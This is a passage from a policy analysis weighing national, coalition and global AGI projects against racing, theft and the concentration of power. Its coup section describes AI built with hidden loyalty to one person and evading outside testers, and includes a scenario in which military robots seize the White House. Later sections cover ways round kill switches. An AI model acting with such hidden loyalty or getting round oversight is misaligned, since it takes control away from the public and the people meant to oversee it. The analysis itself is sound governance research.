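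Aschenbrenner argues for a national project because a large lead would give the United States time for alignment work. He also expected the United States to use its lead to negotiate an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China wouldn't attack first and would then either accept American terms or be easy to overpower. The plan also assumes that an American government would want the safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares much about alignment.

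Both sides agree that a close race is bad for safety, but they disagree about whether the United States can get far ahead without provoking an attack. A lead of a few months might allow time for a short safety programme without looking decisive to anyone. If alignment takes years, though, the project would need a much longer lead, which a frightened rival would try hardest to prevent. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore works best if alignment is fairly quick or China is slow to notice what is happening.

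A government could also merge its AI companies to stop them racing each other, without any plan to dominate other countries. Katzke and Futerman's argument wouldn't apply to that government's motives, but a rival would see the same secure sites and pooled computing power as in a project that did seek dominance. The rival would have to trust that the project was peaceful unless it was allowed to inspect it.

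### Is China racing to superintelligence?

All of this matters less if China isn't trying to build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues think there is little public sign that it is. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't see Chinese officials talking in public as though they were trying to win a race. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that almost all of the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence came from people and organisations linked to the United States. Many of these people work in the technology industry, which benefits from looser rules. Rendall and colleagues add that the American government hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

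Other evidence suggests that China may be racing toward superintelligence. NBC News reported in October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. DeepSeek and Alibaba have named AGI as a goal. The distillation documents show a determined effort to keep up with American models, although a country might want good AI for its factories and offices without caring who reaches superintelligence first.

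Public statements can't settle whether China is racing, because a government that was racing might hide it. A secret programme would need many chips and well-known researchers, so the absence of any visible sign is some evidence that there isn't a large one. It is weaker evidence about what China would do next. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing if it comes to believe that the United States already is, and a national project with the declared aim of beating China would give it good reason to believe that. The Manhattan Project raced a German programme that had largely stopped, but an American AGI project could have a worse result by prompting China to start the kind of programme the project was meant to beat.

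### National, coalition and global projects compared

| | National | Coalition | Global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival great power | Outside, with reasons to steal or sabotage | Outside, but with fewer ways to get chips | Inside, unless it cheats or leaves |
| Companies in member countries | One government's law | Several governments' laws | Depends on each member's enforcement |
| Published models | Can stop only its own companies | Can stop only members' companies | Can stop most major developers |
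| Stolen weights | A foreign rival is the likeliest thief | The same thief, with more sites to target | Members have less need to steal, but may keep copies |

To hold China back, a national project would depend on chip controls that other countries help to enforce, and on security that might provoke an attack if it worked. The project could probably pause for months without falling behind, judging by Scher and colleagues' estimate of six months for an American pause.

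The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines and South Korea makes many of the memory chips, so a coalition that included both could enforce export controls more reliably than the United States could alone. The coalition would not reassure China, because AGI would still be a possible weapon, held by a group of countries instead of by the United States alone.

Only a global project could make inspections mutual and stop the main developers on both sides from publishing their weights. It would still need research restrictions to hold back everyone else, and efficiency gains would still limit how long inspectors could concentrate on large data centres. If today's frontier capabilities come within reach of small clusters in about four years, a global ban agreed now would give inspectors those four years, but a ban agreed three years from now would give them only one.

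## Who would control the project, and could it be captured?

Chip controls, inspections and secure data centres would give a single project time for safety work by keeping everyone else behind. They would also leave everyone else less able to resist if the people in charge misused the project. A president could take over a national project, and the strongest member could take over a coalition one.

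### One Western project or several?

In Forethought's 2024 note on merging Western AGI development, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare how a single project and several projects would affect racing, the security of model weights and the concentration of power.

A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but Hadshar and Davidson expect the improvement to be smaller than it looks, because governments could regulate several companies and companies also compete on safety. A merger could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead, but China might respond with its own merger or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

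The effect on security is just as hard to judge. A single project would have fewer security systems for spies to break and more government help defending them, but it would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start earlier. Suppose a foreign intelligence service has a 20% chance of stealing the weights from each of three companies, and its attempts succeed or fail independently. It then has a 49% chance of stealing from at least one. Merging the companies would improve security if the service's chance against the merged project were 40%, but would worsen it if the target's greater value raised that chance to 55%. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to stop weaker attackers than to stop China, which is capable and highly motivated.

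According to a RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. But a government could give that help to several companies, or require all of them to meet the same security standard.

Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, if not about how much. They describe three ways this would happen.

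Merging AGI developers into a single project risks losing capable critics. If a company rigs its models to favour its owners, a rival at the frontier has the expertise to find out and a commercial reason to make it public. After a merger, there may be nobody outside the project with both.

Outsiders would also get less access to advanced AI. Competing companies have to sell good models soon and at a reasonable price, or they lose customers. A monopolist can keep its best models for itself, leaving others with weaker tools for earning a living, checking the project's claims or defending themselves.

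The project would probably also grow closer to the government. The president has limited attention, so the White House could hardly run five AI companies day to day, but it might run one. The project would gain the state's resources, and the two would be less able to check each other.

Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect of merging AGI projects into one very unclear, but their best guess is that it's probably net bad. They doubt it would reduce the risk of AI taking over by much, since China would speed up and regulation could curb domestic racing anyway. They would reconsider if a single project were the only kind that could be made secure, if regulation failed, if China couldn't keep up, or if somebody designed convincing checks on the project's power. They also think the gap between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project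 and several.

Their confidence in regulation looks less justified two years later. By December 2026, the leading American companies had agreed to voluntary safety audits, but no federal rule limited how fast they could train stronger models. That weakens one of their reasons for preferring several projects, but it also makes the same government harder to trust with a single project.

### How a small group could seize power

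A coup can succeed with few soldiers, but only if the rest of the army stands aside. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. In mature democracies, soldiers rarely cooperate with a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove the need for cooperation by replacing the people who might refuse. They focus on future systems that outperform the best human experts at hacking, weapons design and political strategy, and identify three things that would make a coup easier.

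The AI might openly obey one person. For example, an army might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority. In a crisis, the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

The AI might also be secretly loyal to one person while appearing to serve everyone. An executive could tell AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that, until one ended up in military equipment. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they can act on them. Building a secret loyalty into a prominent model without colleagues noticing would be very difficult today because it would take so much human work, but it would be easier if AI did that work.

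Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates its own research, the first four months would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be like having ChatGPT when everyone else had GPT-2, a model that could barely write a coherent page.

In one of the paper's invented scenarios, the US government merges frontier development in 2030 and gives the project's director broad authority. The director replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has them build secret loyalty to him into every later model. Outside testers are years behind and find nothing, so the military deploys the systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the military's robots surround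 the White House. The scenario shows how a second developer could help, though it isn't evidence that any of this is likely. A rival with equally good AI might have found the hidden loyalty before the military bought the robots.

Davidson and colleagues conclude that a single project would raise the risk of a coup, because it makes exclusive access and undetected loyalties more likely and leaves the military with one supplier. The table applies their reasoning to each route, assuming a government runs the project.

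| Route to power | What it requires | Effect of a single project |
|---|---|---|
| Robots follow a leader's illegal orders | A badly designed chain of command | Easier if the leader also controls the developer |
| Military AI secretly serves somebody | A loyalty that testers miss | Easier, since no equal can test it |
| Somebody hacks the military's AI | Far better hacking tools than the defenders have | Easier, since few people have the tools and systems share flaws |
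| Somebody secretly builds a robot army | Automated research and factories | Harder for a company, easier for officials |
| An elected leader gradually removes checks | Superior political advice and surveillance | Easier if the leader controls access to the AI |
| A company outgrows the state | A lasting private monopoly | Harder |

A government project would mainly shift the danger from executives to officials. Davidson and colleagues recommend avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. If a government goes ahead, they want several companies to sell access to the project's models, and legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project. No senior official should be able to make the most dangerous decisions alone.

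### Could the project become a world government?

Whoever captured the project might gain power over far more than one country. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) explains how the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government.

Even if researchers solved alignment, somebody would still have to decide what the AGI should do when its written principles are unclear. By default, that would be the project's governing board. If the AGI quickly improved itself into superintelligence, the board would control a system that might automate almost the entire economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a rival. Other people would then have a say only if the board gave them one.

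This requires AI progress to be very fast, last a long time and depend little on outside suppliers. MacAskill and Hadshar think a burst of self-improvement is fairly likely, but they don't claim to know how large it would be. If progress stalled, competitors would catch up and existing governments would stay in charge.

They consider a private company the least likely to get this far, because its government already has an army and can monitor the company and step in. A government project has no such authority above it. Other countries could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but this pressure would be weaker against a coalition that already included the chipmaking countries. Bringing in allies would therefore leave outsiders less able to resist if one person captured the project, although it would also make such a capture harder.

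MacAskill and Hadshar would want a coalition of democracies to run the project under temporary rules if it might end up governing the world. They worry that a global democracy could vote for authoritarian rule. In a survey in 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

They also argue that going from one ruler to 100 million represented people is a much bigger gain than going from 100 million to eight billion, because the first step multiplies the number by 100 million and the second only by 80. But that assumes each doubling of the number is equally valuable. Someone who gives every person equal weight would object that the coalition leaves out most of humanity.

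### Four ways to capture a project

A head of state or project director would begin with legitimate authority, so each step toward capturing the project might look like ordinary management. They could demand unrestricted use of the best models on security grounds, then replace independent-minded staff with obedient AI.

A contractor could capture the project through training. Engineers at the company hired under MacAskill's plan would know the model better than any of the founding governments would, and they could give it a hidden loyalty before the founders divided up the weights. The founders would then guard, and eventually deploy, a model that already served somebody else. Choosing a contractor takes two thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could block a replacement for a company it favoured.

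The dominant member state could seize the project openly by sending troops to the data centres on its territory and telling its partners that their votes no longer counted.

The project's own staff could also build a secret loyalty into the AI, and Davidson and colleagues think major foreign adversaries would probably have agents on the staff. But for now staff are also a safeguard, because a large group of researchers is hard to corrupt and any of them might report a crime. That protection disappears if AI takes over the research and only a few senior people remain. Davidson and colleagues therefore want employees to keep some influence over development even after AI could replace them.

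### Would the safeguards hold?

MacAskill's plan has the most concrete protections against a takeover by the host state: weighted votes, kill switches and model weights divided among the founders. These protections would have to restrain the United States, which would hold half of the project's computing power.

The voting rules would be the easiest safeguard to bypass. Under the draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, enforcement is a major decision, so the United States could veto any action against itself.

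A kill switch could work without a vote, but the host would control the building. If the switch stops the computers when it receives a signal, the host can cut the cable. If it stops them when a regular signal fails to arrive, cutting the cable won't help, but engineers with enough time could replace the parts. The switch would delay a takeover, perhaps long enough for the other founders to respond.

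Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept kill switches, and suggests that each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy its own. If the other eight founders owned half of the chips and destroyed them, better algorithms would make up for the loss in less than five months, at the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated. Recovery might take somewhat longer, because the United States would have fewer chips for the experiments that produce those algorithms.

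The founders would also have to decide when to use a switch. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, relies on a similar threat between the United States and China, but keeps several developers instead of merging them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan is meant to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Each could destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own by doing so. They would also jointly control the supply of new chips and audit each other's data centres.

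A critique of the plan, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that it contains no procedure for settling disputes before they get that far. Experts might never agree on whether an AI project had become dangerous, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that deliberately vulnerable data centres could tempt a government to seize or destroy them during a false alarm. America's partners in a coalition would have a similar problem, because using the switch early might wreck the project over a misunderstanding, but the switch might no longer work by the time they had proof.

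The host would be most tempted to take over once the AGI was running and useful, and by then the founders would have unlocked the divided weights. Locking the model again wouldn't remove the knowledge of how to build it. If the original training run took three months on all the project's chips, American engineers could repeat it in about six months on their half.

A far superior AI would weaken all three protections. If only the United States could use it, the AI could look for flaws in the kill switches and encryption faster than the other founders could repair them. It could also advise on how to turn those founders against each other. Their best defence would be to run the same AI in their own half of the data centres, which would remove the host's advantage. Equal access to the working model may therefore protect them better than a veto, although every extra copy would add to the risk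 of theft.

### Would checks on paper survive?

Other safeguards depend on the project keeping its promises, such as to sell access to its models, submit to audits or stay out of politics. Hadshar and Davidson think such promises would be less reliable than competition, because a monopoly may lose nothing by breaking them, while a company that stops offering good products loses customers to its rivals. They haven't seen a convincing plan for stopping a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

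One commenter on the *AI 2040* critique argues more generally that every plan to spread power widely has a nearly identical version in which the people carrying it out keep the power for themselves, and that those people decide which version happens.

Davidson and colleagues offer the Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing decisions between countries. Under this wartime deal, a joint committee of Americans, Britons and Canadians managed the development of atomic weapons. The precedent isn't encouraging, because Congress cut Britain off from atomic secrets within a year of the war's end.

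Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many protections, but think the protections would still lower the risk of a leader seizing power. One person couldn't remove some of them, such as legislative oversight. Leaders might also never consider seizing power unless they saw an easy opportunity. And powerful people don't always take all the power they can. The paper notes that most American presidents followed George Washington's example and didn't seek a third term. That custom had no legal force, and it held until 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt won a third term while war was spreading in Europe. A government would be most likely to create an AGI project in a similar emergency.

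### Would allies be an effective check?

MacAskill argues that allies would insist on limits, because each would fear losing power to the others. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* makes the related argument that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but several are unlikely to do so together.

In a simple model by MacAskill and Hadshar, each country has a 20% chance of having a leader who would try to make the project autocratic. If *n* countries would have to conspire, the chance of autocracy is 0.2ⁿ, which falls from 20% with one country to 0.16% with four.

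The model assumes that the countries fail independently. In a comment on the forum version, Ebenezer Dukakis warns that failures could be correlated, since political movements cross borders. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a war or political movement that turns all four leaders authoritarian at once, and the rest of each country's 20% risk is independent. The chance that all four fail is then about 5%, roughly 30 times as high as in the original model.

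The choice of *n* matters even more. If a takeover needs the agreement of six founders, *n* is six, and the risk is tiny even compared with the risk when *n* is four. If the United States can occupy its data centres and run the AGI there, *n* is one, and the coalition is as exposed to a takeover as a national project. The other founders reduce the risk only as far as they can physically stop the host, which depends on what they control and how soon they notice the attempt.

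### Private companies concentrate power too

If no government project builds AGI, a private company may. MacAskill and Hadshar expect a privately built AGI to follow either the company's chief executive or its governance rules. The chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it once the AGI was working. Even if the rules were followed, power would belong to the largest shareholders, who are a small part of society. Company governance rules were never designed to limit political power, whereas democratic governments have at least some experience of doing so.

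That experience may not be enough. Another commenter, damc4, points out that no democracy has been tested in a situation where officials could seize so much power so quickly. MacAskill and Hadshar also acknowledge that governments face fewer checks than companies.

Leaving AGI to several private developers wouldn't remove the danger either. Davidson and colleagues think leaders inside AI projects are most likely to create secret loyalties, and see a serious risk even when several companies are equally capable. A co-author of *AI 2040: Plan A*, replying to the critique, argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's current plans concentrate power at least as much as older proposals for a central project.

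Separate companies make it easier for somebody to refuse a government's demands. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026 because it was independent, even if the Pentagon could then turn to OpenAI. The military could also buy AI from several developers and have the systems monitor each other. Both protections need at least two developers of similar ability.

Frontier AI development may become more concentrated. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to drive some developers out, and the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead of the rest. But they also count more than 20 groups that have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades, which is evidence against growing concentration.

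Hadshar and Davidson don't think a monopoly is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two companies can share the revenue and both make a profit. A government could keep one company from getting too far ahead by requiring it to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also make the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with at most a tenth of its best model's effective compute. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, that would limit the lead to about 15 months, and to less as progress sped up.

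Such a rule would limit the leader's power, but it would also give its rivals what they need to keep racing. A careful leader might have wanted to use a longer lead to work on safety.

### When would a merger be worth the risk?

Suppose an AI takeover and a permanent human dictatorship would be equally bad. A merger is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a takeover by more than it raises the chance of a dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, so a merger that halved it would reduce the risk by less than five percentage points, and a five-point rise in the risk of dictatorship would outweigh that. Someone who put the chance of a takeover at 50% would expect the same merger to reduce it by 25 points, and could accept a much larger increase in the risk of dictatorship.

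Supporters of a single project are right only if alignment is hard enough that competing companies would probably fail at it, and if merging them would slow development without making China speed up. The checks on the project would also have to keep working after its AI surpassed everyone outside the project. That probably requires giving legislators or allies their own working access to the best models, and finding a way to detect secret loyalties without relying on the project's own assurances.

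The case against a single project depends on alignment being manageable under competition, with regulation that makes companies take enough care. It also depends on several developers staying close enough in capability to check each other, even when AI is improving itself. If one company wins outright, its chief executive would hold the concentrated power that opponents feared from a single project.

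In a footnote to the proposal for an international project, MacAskill says he has become more hesitant about the idea because he now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly muted and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. But muted self-improvement would also make a single project less likely to become powerful enough to rule the world, which is the worst fear about a merger.
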